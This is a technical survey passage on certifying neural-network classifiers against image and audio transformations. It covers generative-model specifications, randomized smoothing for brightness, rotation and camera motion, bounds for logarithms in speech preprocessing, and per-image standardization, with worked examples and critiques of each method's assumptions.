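Another way to connect a state to an image is to train a second network to generate one from the other. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft that steers from camera images while taxiing. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation in the image. Connecting its output to the controller's input reduces the verification problem to one with four inputs.

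The reduction required a less faithful model of the camera. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the study shrank color images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16, which reduced 216,000 values to 128. The study also replaced the original generator, which imitates the camera, with a smaller network trained to imitate that generator. The proof therefore applies to the smaller network.

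Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, apply the idea to classifiers. Their generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns a changed version of x. The query becomes:

for every z of size at most δ, f(G(x, z)) gives the correct class.

Such generators usually end in an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and ReLUs can't represent that function exactly. Wu and colleagues first bound the curve loosely. If the solver returns a counterexample that the real curve rules out, they tighten the bounds around that point and run the solver again.

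As with the sheared digits in the verification competition, a proof covers only images the generator can produce. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, describe how this can mislead. If a generator draws every amount of snow the same way, the classifier gives the same answer each time, and the verifier reports that the classifier is robust to snow. A generator may also produce blurred pictures that differ from anything a camera records. The homography and polygon methods have assumptions too, but an engineer can measure a focal length or the flatness of a sign. No comparable measurement shows whether a generator can draw all kinds of snowfall.

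Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality. They reply that changes such as snow on a road sign have no simple formula, so the alternative is to leave them out of formal verification. Testing doesn't fill the gap, as Hanspal and Lomuscio argue, because it can try only finitely many of the generator's images. Wu and colleagues' argument about formulas is strong for weather but weaker for much of what they demonstrate, because their sample images show not only fog but also changes of scale, brightness, contrast and blur, which do have formulas.

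Wu and colleagues also point out that a counterexample is useful whether the fault lies with the classifier or the generator, since a person can look at the picture and decide. But a successful proof produces no picture to inspect, so nothing reveals which kinds of snow the generator misses. They cite a theorem showing that, if training goes well enough, the generator can, with high probability, come within a small distance β of a real changed image. The real image may still lie just outside the verified set. Adding noise of size β to the generator's output would cover it but loosen the bounds, and the guarantee would remain statistical.

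Hanspal and Lomuscio remove the generator from the proof. They divide the classifier into early layers, which extract features from the image, and later layers, which choose the class. An added invertible layer translates the features into a space where, for example, a line connects two views of the same object. The verifier converts that line back into features and checks only the later layers. Turning counterexamples into pictures still requires a generator.

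This shortens the computation considerably. For one face classifier with 72,000 ReLUs, a verifier that also had to analyze a large generator proved none of 100 queries and left 79 undecided. The new method decided all 100 and proved 95 or 96, taking about two seconds or less for each. The two methods verify slightly different sets, so the higher share of proofs isn't purely a gain in precision. Many counterexamples also stopped working when the generator rendered them as images. For a dataset of faces, only 34 percent of the images still fooled the classifier, although a short search nearby found one that did in every case.

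Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method can leave out images it should cover. A line between the features of a front view and a side view doesn't necessarily pass through the features of the views in between. They measure how far known intermediate views lie from the line. This check can reveal a poor specification, but it can't prove that a specification is complete.

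## Statistical guarantees by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which runs f on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a clear margin, a theorem guarantees that g returns the same class for every input in some region around the original. The theorem uses only f's outputs, so the network can have any size or architecture.

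The original method, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. One classifier was provably right on 49 percent of them for every change with an ℓ₂ norm below 127/255, or about 0.5. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. But brightening a 224 by 224 color image by 0.4 changes 150,528 values, for an ℓ₂ norm of 155. Later methods therefore randomize the transformation parameter instead of the pixels.

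### From a vote share to a certified range

Let the parameter be a brightness shift. For an image x, the program draws shifts b from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and g returns the class that f most often gives to x + b. Let p be the probability that f returns this winning class. If p is above one half, g returns the same class for x + γ whenever

|γ| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

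Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. (If a separate upper limit q on the runner-up's probability is known, the range becomes σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be wider.)

To derive the formula, suppose the input image is already brightened by γ. The program adds a random shift b, so f receives the original image with a total shift of γ + b. The possible images are the same as before, but their shifts are now centered at γ instead of 0. For a positive γ, the worst possible f is right for every total shift below some threshold and wrong above it. Since f was right with probability p without the brightening, the threshold is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). As long as γ is below this threshold, more than half of the votes are still right.

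For example, suppose σ is 0.1 and f gives the winning class for 950 of 1,000 shifted copies. A standard binomial calculation gives a lower bound of 0.931 on p with 99 percent confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.931) is 1.48, the certified range is ±0.148, or about 38 of the 255 brightness steps. If the image is 0.1 brighter, the vote share is still at least Φ(1.48 − 1), which is 0.68.

The number of votes limits the range. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, the 99 percent lower confidence bound on p is only 0.9954, which gives a range of 2.6σ. A larger σ extends the range, but f must then correctly classify copies that are altered more strongly.

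### Changes that don't add up

The derivation relies on the fact that shifting by γ and then by b is the same as shifting once by γ + b. Contrast changes compose the same way if the parameter k multiplies every pixel by eᵏ, because the exponents add. If a combined contrast and brightness change (k, b) turns x into eᵏ(x + b), applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) equals a single change with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂. The brightness terms no longer just add, so the certified range needs a correction.

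Clipping breaks the rule that two successive brightness shifts equal a single shift by their sum. For example, brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3 and clipping gives 1, and then darkening it by 0.3 gives 0.7. A single shift by the sum, zero, would leave the pixel at 0.9.

Rotation breaks it too, because software interpolates each time. Take a 3 by 3 image with one bright pixel, and rotate it counterclockwise with bilinear interpolation:

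```
original      45° once            45° twice            90° once
0  0  0       0   0.21  0.59      0.12  0.38  0.12     0  1  0
0  0  1       0   0     0.21      0.04  0     0.04     0  0  0
0  0  0       0   0     0         0     0     0        0  0  0
```

A single quarter turn moves the bright pixel to the top without loss. In the first of the two smaller turns, the top right corner takes its value from a point 0.41 pixels beyond the bright pixel, so it gets 0.59. In the second, the top pixel takes its value from a point between four old pixels. The corner has a weight of 0.5, and its two neighbors, each with value 0.21, have a weight of 0.21 each, so the top pixel gets 0.5 · 0.59 + 2 · 0.21 · 0.21 = 0.38. The ℓ₂ distance between the last two pictures is 0.65.

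Rounding adds a smaller error. The top pixel ends at 96 if the software rounds to whole brightness steps after each turn, and at 97 if it rounds only at the end.

When a smoothed classifier receives a rotated image, it has to rotate the image again to make the copies used in the vote. These copies differ from the ones the formula assumes, so the formula no longer guarantees the certified range.

### Allowing for the interpolation error

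Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, first ignore the error. This gives a heuristic defense, which has no guarantee but can work well. On CIFAR-10 images, each rotated by the worst of 100 random angles of up to 30 degrees, an ordinary network classified 26 percent correctly and the vote 85 percent.

A second vote inside the first provides a guarantee. For every random angle, an inner classifier adds pixel noise to the rotated image and votes over the noisy copies, so its answer stays the same within some ℓ₂ distance E. If the interpolation error never exceeds E, the inner classifier gives the same answer for an image rotated twice as for one rotated once by the total angle, and the Gaussian formula applies again. If the error exceeds E for a small share ρ of the random angles, p falls by ρ.

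The second vote multiplies the number of network runs. For CIFAR-10, E was 0.55 and the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the winner of the inner vote needed about 97 percent of the votes. With 50 angles and 15,000 noisy copies of each, one certificate took at least 750,000 network runs and about 90 seconds.

The certificate's coverage depends on how E is computed. The tightest version computes E separately for each original test image. This gives a distributional guarantee, meaning that certified accuracy on the test set estimates certified accuracy on new images of the same kind. This version can't certify a particular image in use, because the system receives only the rotated image and can't recover the original by rotating it back. Fischer and colleagues point out that deterministic proofs for rotations, including DeepG's, have the same limit.

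A second version estimates one E that holds for, say, 99 percent of images from the training distribution. The system can then certify an incoming image, provided that its original isn't among the exceptions. In a test on 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits, the system classified 91 correctly and certified that their originals would get the same class.

The individual guarantee does not depend on the distribution. For each pixel, the program computes an interval that covers its value in every original that could have produced the received image within the allowed angles. It then bounds the error for all of those originals. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, the classifier was right on 82 percent of the attacked images and certified 81 percent. For translations of up to one pixel in each direction, the figures were 75 and 59 percent. The main experiments with this version use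 only MNIST because the intervals are loose.

With the shared E, certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees was 85 percent on MNIST, 25 percent on CIFAR-10 and 50 percent on a ten-class version of ImageNet, at 99 percent confidence. The ImageNet figure has a weaker meaning. Bounding the error over all attack angles took too long for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error at ten random angles. The certificate therefore holds against randomly chosen rotations and may fail against the worst one. (These numbers replace those in the conference version, which had a bug.)

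### Covering the gaps between sampled angles

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur qualify, as do whole-pixel translations with reflected edges. When two blurs are combined, their squared radii add. *TSS* randomizes the parameter of these transformations, with a correction where parameters don't simply add. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies combinations of resolvable transformations differently, by showing that the smoothed classifier's output changes at a limited rate as the parameters change.

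Rotation and scaling are only differentially resolvable, which means that a resolvable transformation can turn one rotated version of an image into any other. The simplest choice is to add the difference between the two pictures. TSS therefore randomizes pixels for these transformations instead of the angle:

1. It rotates the original image by N evenly spaced angles.
2. For each rotated image, it votes over copies with pixel noise. This gives an ℓ₂ radius within which the answer can't change, and R is the smallest of these radii.
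3. It computes an upper bound M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N.
4. If all the votes agree on the right class and M is below R, the certificate covers every angle in the range.

No step rotates an image twice, so the composition error never arises. To find M, the program measures distances at n finer angles between each pair of neighboring angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the distances in between, as DeepG does for pixel values. Li and colleagues used N = 556 and n = 200 on CIFAR-10, so the program checked about 110,000 small intervals but ran the network to collect votes at only 556 angles.

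The TSS experiments used 500 ImageNet images and allowed each certificate a 0.1 percent chance of error. Brightness certificates used 100,000 votes per image, and rotation certificates used up to 10,000 per angle. The attack columns show accuracy under the stronger of two adaptive attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Change | Smoothed, unaltered images | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
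|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to ±40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Rotation, up to ±30° | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |

The ordinary network classified 74.4 percent of the unaltered images correctly. Smoothing for brightness lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and made the classifier far more robust. Smoothing for rotation lowered accuracy by 28 points, and the smoothed classifier did hardly better than the ordinary one under attack, though 30.4 percent of the images came with a certificate. Each ImageNet certificate took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds to compute.

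Both certificates apply to specially prepared images. The brightness formula leaves out clipping, so a white pixel brightened by 0.4 becomes 1.4, which no ordinary image file can hold. An overexposed photograph is therefore outside the certified set. For rotation, TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. The deployed system has to apply the same mask, or the certificate does not cover its inputs.

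The number of votes limits the range of translations that can be certified. With random shifts of σ = 20 pixels, the smoothed classifier was right on 70 percent of the ImageNet images but certified none for translations of up to 100 pixels. That range is 5σ, and 100,000 unanimous votes can certify only 3.8σ, or 76 pixels. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Raising σ to 30 pixels brought the certified accuracy to 50 percent.

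### Learning a transformation that has no formula

Some effects, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no convenient formula for how they combine. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate network to imitate them in the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two encodings back into an image. In the middle layer, changing θ therefore adds a term to the encoded image, much as a brightness shift adds to every pixel. Applying the transformation twice is still not exactly additive, because the program has to encode the altered image again. A second kind of noise, added in the middle layer, accounts for this mismatch.

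If F₁ is linear, with matrix A, the certified range is Φ⁻¹(p)/M*, where M* is the largest value over the parameter range of

√(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the parameter noise and the middle-layer noise. The number d is the size of the difference between A and the rate at which the encoding of the altered picture changes with the parameter, and it measures how far the transformation departs from simple addition. If d is zero, the range is σ₁ · Φ⁻¹(p), the usual formula. With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and d = 0.3, M* is √(16 + 9) = 5, so the range shrinks to 0.2 · Φ⁻¹(p).

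This certificate applies to the surrogate. Hao and colleagues extend it to the real effect by proving that if the two differ by less than ε, the range for the real effect is at least 1 − Aε times the surrogate's, where A is now a constant that depends on the surrogate. The theorem assumes that the difference stays below ε, and low error on sampled pictures doesn't prove this for every picture and parameter, just as sampled angles didn't prove DeepG's bounds.

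After this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.6 percent for zoom blur, 45.3 percent for pixelation and 25.0 percent for defocus blur. None of the baseline methods could certify these effects. Under an adaptive attack, 25.5 percent of the defocused images were still classified correctly, so better bounds could hardly have certified more. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the learned surrogate reached 65.6 percent, somewhat below the 70.6 percent from TSS's direct calculation.

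### Moving cameras and vehicles

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) takes a vote over the model's predictions under random camera movements. The experiments use MetaRoom, a simulated room represented by a dense cloud of colored points. The program draws every view directly from this cloud instead of distorting a previous picture, so two sideways movements equal one movement by their sum, and interpolation errors don't accumulate.

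They certified one kind of movement at a time on 120 test images of 20 objects, using 1,000 random views per image, at 99 percent confidence. The table gives the results for their larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on views with the same kind of movement.

| Camera movement | Correct without movement (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, up to 10 cm | 86.7 | 81.7 |
| Sideways, up to 5 cm | 86.7 | 70.8 |
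| Roll, up to 7° | 95.0 | 88.3 |
| Yaw, up to 2.5° | 99.2 | 96.7 |

The theorem also covers a rotation combined with a translation, assuming that the amounts add when two such movements are made in sequence. They do not add if the second translation is measured along the axes of the rotated camera, because the first rotation has changed which direction is "forwards".

Deterministic verifiers work with much smaller movements in the same room. The competition benchmark described earlier allows shifts of about 0.01 millimeters and, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), turns of about 0.00025 degrees. Those ranges are 10,000 times smaller than 10 centimeters and 2.5 degrees. The benchmark's networks have four or six layers. Part of the difference in range comes from the benchmark's use of pixel boxes.

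The vote requires new views of the scene, so a robot would need a point cloud of its whole surroundings. Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing on a real robot arm, with ten random views per vote. Smoothing raised accuracy under small movements by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, but they computed no certificates in that experiment.

*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces the number of views by adding noise to pixels instead of poses and bounding the change between sampled poses, much as TSS does for rotation. It reports about 80 percent certified accuracy with 30 percent of the projected images. It also presents an extension that needs only a single-frame point cloud.

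Later work goes beyond classifying single images. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A detector returns numbers, such as a confidence score and the corners of a box, so the smoothed version takes the median over noisy copies instead of a vote. If a scene is one standard deviation of the noise away from the nearest sampled scene, its median can't fall below the sampled scene's 16th percentile.

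In 62 simulated driving scenes, the car in front could turn by up to 30 degrees. The best results guaranteed detection with at least 80 percent confidence in every scene. In 33 scenes, they also guaranteed a box whose intersection with the true box had at least half the volume of their union. These guarantees assume the largest change to the sensor data within each small step of the turn occurs at an end of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this only empirically, whereas TSS uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out a larger change in between. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends the work on camera changes from what a robot perceives to the actions it chooses.

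Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, certify robustness without naming a transformation. For each image, they find its 500 nearest neighbors in a dataset and shape the noise to match how these neighbors differ. The certificate covers an ellipsoid that is long in directions where real images vary and short elsewhere. On 100 test faces, with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy for recognizing a smile was 92 percent, compared with 45 percent for equal noise on all pixels.

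The comparison favors the new method because the same σ means different amounts of noise in the two methods. Ordinary smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, while the new method multiplies σ by the natural spread of the neighbors. An image also counts as certified as soon as the vote has a reliable majority, however small the resulting ellipsoid. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions and has no thickness in the others, so a slightly rotated or darkened face will usually lie just outside it. The certificate also applies only to noise based on the original image's neighbors. A deployed system that looked up neighbors for the altered image would use different noise, which the theorem doesn't cover.

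### Compared with a deterministic proof

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote g, so the deployed system must also vote. The original network f may still be wrong for some angles or shifts inside the certified range. Fischer and colleagues needed 5.4 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture with 1,000 rotated copies, and most of that time went to rotating the copies. A network with a deterministic proof needs only one run per picture. The theorem also describes a vote over infinitely many copies, so a finite vote can abstain or, rarely, return a different class.

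The confidence level refers to the random draws made during certification. At 99 percent, an image that doesn't qualify for a certificate has at most a 1 percent chance of getting one. Running the test 100 times and keeping the best result can raise that chance to 63 percent.

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that such false certificates make probabilistic guarantees inadequate for safety-critical uses, and Durand and colleagues call statistical verification incomplete. But false certificates can be made much rarer with only a small loss of certified range. With 1,000 unanimous votes, lowering the permitted chance of a false certificate from one in a hundred to one in a million reduces the range from 2.6σ to 2.2σ. Voting at run time and the assumptions about clipping, surrogates and small steps are harder to remove, because more samples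 don't help.

The main advantage of smoothing is scale. In 2021 it certified rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, when deterministic methods couldn't handle networks of that size. The deterministic results described earlier still go no further than Tiny ImageNet and 5 degrees. On CIFAR-10, where both approaches work, TSS certified 70.6 percent of its test images for rotations of up to 10 degrees and Super-DeepG certified 65 percent, though with different networks.

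## Squares, logarithms and division by image statistics

Some preprocessing steps are continuous but curve in a way that no combination of ReLUs can reproduce. Speech systems square the strength of each frequency and take logarithms. Some image systems divide each image by its own standard deviation, which, unlike a fixed constant, can't be folded into the network's first layer. Sound bounds exist for all of these operations, but they can become very loose, especially when the input to a logarithm or the divisor is close to zero.

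### From sound wave to Mel energies

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the usual speech preprocessing inside the verified function. Their tool, PROVER, starts from the samples of the audio signal. The software cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and processes each one as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
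| Pre-emphasis | Subtract 0.97 times the previous sample, which strengthens high frequencies | Yes |
| Windowing | Multiply the frame by a fixed bell-shaped curve | Yes |
| Fourier transform | Multiply by fixed cosines and sines, giving two numbers per frequency | Yes |
| Squaring | Square both numbers | No |
| Mel filters | Add the two squares, then take weighted sums over frequency bands spaced like human hearing | Yes |
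| Logarithm | Take the logarithm of each band's energy | No |

PROVER merges neighboring linear steps by multiplying their matrices, which reduces the preprocessing to a matrix multiplication, a square, a second matrix multiplication and a logarithm. The result goes to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the frames in order and retains information from earlier ones. Ordinary network layers can express the linear steps. For example, *Kapre* (2017), a library of audio preprocessing layers, computes the Fourier transform with two convolutions.

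### Lines around a square and a logarithm

For x between l and u, the line through the endpoints and the tangent at the midpoint enclose x², as they do for the exponential in gamma correction:

(l + u)x − ((l + u)/2)² ≤ x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The lines are parallel and (u − l)²/4 apart. For x between 1 and 2, they are 3x − 2.25 and 3x − 2.

If the range of x is wide, the tangent can be negative, and the next step can't take the logarithm of a negative energy. For x between 1 and 4, for example, the tangent is 5x − 6.25, which equals −1.25 at x = 1. Ryou and colleagues therefore use a different tangent, which equals a small positive threshold of 0.00001 at that end of the range. If x can be positive or negative, their lower bound is 0.

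The logarithm curves the other way, so the line through the endpoints is the lower bound and the midpoint tangent is the upper one. With m = (l + u)/2:

ln l + (x − l) · ln(u/l)/(u − l) ≤ ln x ≤ x/m − 1 + ln m.

For energies between 1 and 3, this gives 0.549(x − 1) and 0.5x − 0.307. (The paper describes the upper line as parallel to the lower one. Its formula is the tangent, which is correct, whereas a parallel line through the middle of the curve would cross it and give an unsound bound.)

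### Near silence

The slope of ln x is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Suppose that the loudest sample in a recording has size 1 and every sample may change by 0.0001. In a frame of 256 samples, these changes can move one of the Fourier transform's numbers by about 0.009, even without pre-emphasis. The effect on the logarithm depends on how loud that frequency was:

| Fourier value | Its square | Natural logarithm of the square |
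|---|---|---|
| 1 ± 0.009 | 0.982 to 1.018 | −0.018 to 0.018 |
| 0.1 ± 0.009 | 0.0083 to 0.0119 | −4.79 to −4.43 |
| 0.01 ± 0.009 | 0.000001 to 0.000361 | −13.82 to −7.93 |
| 0 ± 0.009 | 0 to 0.000081 | −∞ to −9.42 |

These are the true ranges, so a better verifier can't narrow them. A change too small to matter in a loud band can move a quiet band's value by several units. In silence, the value has no lower limit.

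Audio software avoids the logarithm of zero by replacing any energy below a floor constant c with c. The logarithm's slope is then at most 1/c, and a verifier can write the floor exactly as c + ReLU(x − c). With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, the last row of the table starts at −23.03 instead of −∞, but the range is still very wide and the linear bounds fit it badly. Halfway along the energy range, the linear lower bound is −16.2, while the true logarithm is −10.1. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the range starts at −11.51, and the same error shrinks from 6.1 to 0.5.

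A larger floor therefore makes verification easier, but the proof applies to the deployed system only if that system uses the same floor. If the verified graph has a floor of 10⁻⁵ and the deployed code has a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, the network receives −23.03 for a silent band, while the proof covers no values below −11.51.

Common software differs in its default floors. When the Python audio library librosa converts energies to decibels, it applies a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ and then a second floor 80 decibels below the recording's peak. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.amplitude_to_DB* omits the second floor unless the user sets it. The preprocessing code of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, in a copy on Hugging Face, has both floors.

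The second floor depends on the loudest value in the clip. If a click raises the peak energy tenfold, every value at the floor rises by 10 decibels. A verifier can encode this with maximum operations, but interval bounds would treat the values at the floor as if they could change independently. PyTorch's documentation also warns that a clip cut into snippets may give different values from the full clip. A proof about a one-second snippet may therefore not apply to the same second of audio in a longer recording.

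### Certified speech classifiers

Ryou and colleagues measured the permitted change in decibels relative to the loudest sample. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten, so at −80 dB each sample can change by one ten-thousandth of the peak. They tested two datasets, using the first 100 correctly classified recordings for the spoken digits:

- Spoken digits (FSDD), with a network that was 83.6 percent accurate: PROVER proved 86 percent of the recordings robust at −90 dB and 70 percent at −80 dB.
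- Google Speech Commands (GSC), with 35 different words and a network that was 80 percent accurate: a version of PROVER that adjusts its bounds to each query proved 75 percent at −110 dB and 46 percent at −100 dB.

Replacing the linear bounds on the square and logarithm with intervals lowered the digit results from 86 to 61 percent and from 70 to 20 percent.

The changes are tiny. In a 16-bit recording at full volume, a change of −90 dB is about the smallest difference the file can store, and a change of −100 dB is about a third of that.

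Later work has improved these figures only slightly. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies star sets, a different set representation, to audio networks. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes tighter bounds for the products inside an LSTM. Its tool, DeepPrism, verified 46 percent of the GSC recordings at −100 dB, compared with 44 percent for PROVER with one pair of bounds per product. At −80 dB, both verified 3 percent. For digits at −80 dB, DeepPrism verified 72 percent and PROVER 70 percent.

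On images of handwritten digits, the same improvement raised the share of cases proved from 49 to 68 percent in one test. The much smaller gain on speech suggests that the LSTM's products aren't the main obstacle there. The logarithm might be, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the pipeline. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, added noise either to the waveform or to the logarithms of the Mel energies. For environmental sounds, they certified 65.5 percent of the recordings with noise on the waveform and 68.4 percent with noise on the logarithms. The second method isn't necessarily better, because its certificates cover changes to the logarithms without specifying the corresponding changes to the sound.

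The waveform smoothing method certified 92.1 percent of spoken commands, counting every certificate of nonzero size. The median certificate covered changes with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 0.05 percent of the recording's norm. PROVER's box at −80 dB includes changes of 0.1 percent of that norm if the recording's average level is a tenth of its peak. So smoothing's higher percentage doesn't mean that it covered louder noise than PROVER did. The networks and vocabularies also differ.

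In another test, Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to between −1 and 1, and the certified share of spoken commands fell from 92.3 to 80.1 percent. The drop probably reflects distorted recordings more than altered noise, although they present the clipping as a change to the noise. Their signal-to-noise figures imply that they had scaled each recording to an average level of about 1, so clipping removes much of the sound even without noise.

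### Dividing an image by its own standard deviation

Per-image standardization subtracts the image's mean from each pixel and divides by the image's standard deviation. Every output pixel then depends on every raw pixel. (Automatic contrast based on percentiles also uses statistics of the image, but it has to sort the pixels first.)

Suppose an image has three pixels, a, b and c, with values 100, 120 and 140 on the 0–255 scale, and each can change by up to 8. Before any change, the standardized value of c is 20/16.3 = 1.22. The table compares two ways of bounding this value under the changes. The first applies intervals to every operation. The second writes c minus the mean as one linear formula, (2c − a − b)/3, and uses intervals only from there on.

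| Quantity | Intervals throughout | Linear subtraction first | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third pixel minus mean | [4, 36] | [9.3, 30.7] | [9.3, 30.7] |
| Standard deviation | [3.3, 30.8] | [7.6, 25.8] | [9.8, 23.2] |
| Standardized third pixel | [0.13, 11.02] | [0.36, 4.02] | [0.82, 1.41] |

Subtracting the mean is linear, so a verifier can do it exactly, as *STR-Cert* (2024) does for text recognition. The remaining error comes mainly from the division, because interval arithmetic divides the largest difference from the mean by the smallest standard deviation, even though a pixel far from the mean makes the standard deviation larger.

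A simple formula removes much of this error. Transformer networks contain a step called layer normalization, which standardizes a list of d numbers in the same way. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that none of the results can exceed √(d − 1) in size. The results add up to zero and their squares add up to d. If one of them is z, the others add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Then z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which simplifies to z² ≤ d − 1. For three pixels the limit is √2, which reduces the upper bound from 4.02 to 1.41. For a 224 by 224 color image, with 150,528 values, the limit is 388, which is far too large to help with an ordinary photograph.

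The divisor approaches zero when the image is nearly uniform. The pixels 120, 120 and 121 standardize to −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, while 121, 121 and 120 give the same numbers with opposite signs. Changing each pixel by one brightness step therefore moves the third value from one end of its possible range to the other. As with the logarithm near silence, the function really does vary this much, so tighter bounds can't remove the variation.

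Software also uses a floor to prevent division by zero. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization* divides by the standard deviation or by 1/√N, whichever is larger, where N is the number of values in the image. Layer normalization usually adds a small constant ε to the variance instead. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the slope of layer normalization is then at most 1/√(variance + ε). For the common choice of ε = 0.00001, this bound is never more than about 316.

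Here too, the verified graph has to match the deployed code, including the scale of the pixels. Standardization would give the same result for pixels from 0 to 255 as for pixels from 0 to 1, but TensorFlow puts a floor on the standard deviation, which can make the results differ. If a single value in an otherwise uniform 224 by 224 color image is one brightness step higher than the rest, it standardizes to about 388 on the 0–255 scale and about 1.5 on the 0–1 scale.

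Linear bounds can handle the whole calculation as a chain of squares, a square root, a reciprocal and a product. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give rules for each step and measure how much the division weakens the certified result. They let one word's vector change in the input to a one-layer transformer that classifies restaurant and shop reviews, and compared the certified distance with the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer. With ordinary layer normalization, the certified distance averaged 0.13 percent of the distance to that word. After they removed the division and retrained the network, it averaged 48 percent, and accuracy fell only from 91.7 to 91.5 percent. They explain that the lower bound on a square is zero whenever a value might equal the mean, so the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small.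 However, this network standardizes three times, while preprocessing does so only once.

Standardization also guarantees some properties without verification. If every pixel x becomes ax + b, with the same positive a and the same b for the whole image, the mean and standard deviation change accordingly and the standardized image stays the same. The network is therefore robust to every brightness and contrast change that causes no clipping and keeps the standard deviation above the floor. A verifier that bounds each step separately loses this invariance. For the three-pixel image and a contrast factor between 0.9 and 1.1, interval bounds put the third value between 1.00 and 1.50, although it is always 1.22.

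An engineer who can retrain the network could follow Shi and colleagues and drop the division, or divide by a fixed number. Either choice turns standardization into an exact linear layer. Subtracting the mean would still cancel brightness shifts, but changes in contrast would now reach the later layers, so a verifier would have to prove robustness to them.

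## Rounding, sorting and cropping: steps with jumps or changing structure

In almost every step so far, a small enough change in the raw input produces only a small change in the network's input. Some common steps don't have this property. Rounding jumps from one whole number to the next, histogram equalization depends on the order of the pixel values, and a crop around a detected object moves if the detector selects a different object.

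Any step with bounded outputs, including one with jumps or changing structure, has a trivial sound encoding. For example, an 8-bit pixel always lies between 0 and 255. But a robustness proof from that bound would require the classifier to give every possible image the same class. In practice, an encoding fails either because its bounds are too loose to prove anything or because nobody knows exactly what the step computes. These failures come from jumps, dependence on order, dependence on an earlier decision, and random or unspecified behavior.

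### Rounding to whole brightness steps

Rounding x to the nearest whole number has sound linear bounds of x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, but interval bounds are tighter for a single value. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if x lies between l and u, the result lies between round(l) and round(u) and can reach both. For x between 99.6 and 100.4, the interval bounds give exactly 100, while the linear bounds allow values from 99.1 to 100.9.

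Linear bounds are tighter than intervals when several values vary together. Suppose a brightness shift b between −10 and 10 turns two pixels into 50 + b and 20 + b, and both are then rounded. Their difference is always 30. Intervals give a range of 10 to 50 for this difference, while linear bounds give 29 to 31.

A verifier without a rounding operation can use the same lines by adding independent noise of up to half a brightness step to every pixel. This noise is small compared with a raw budget of 8 steps but large compared with the best bounds for rotation. For the earlier rotated pixel, rounding widens the gap between the two lines from 0.1 to 1.1 steps, and dividing the angle range doesn't remove the extra width. A program also can't apply DeepG's Lipschitz correction to the rounded curve, because the slope at a jump has no limit. It has to bound the unrounded curve and then add the half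 step.

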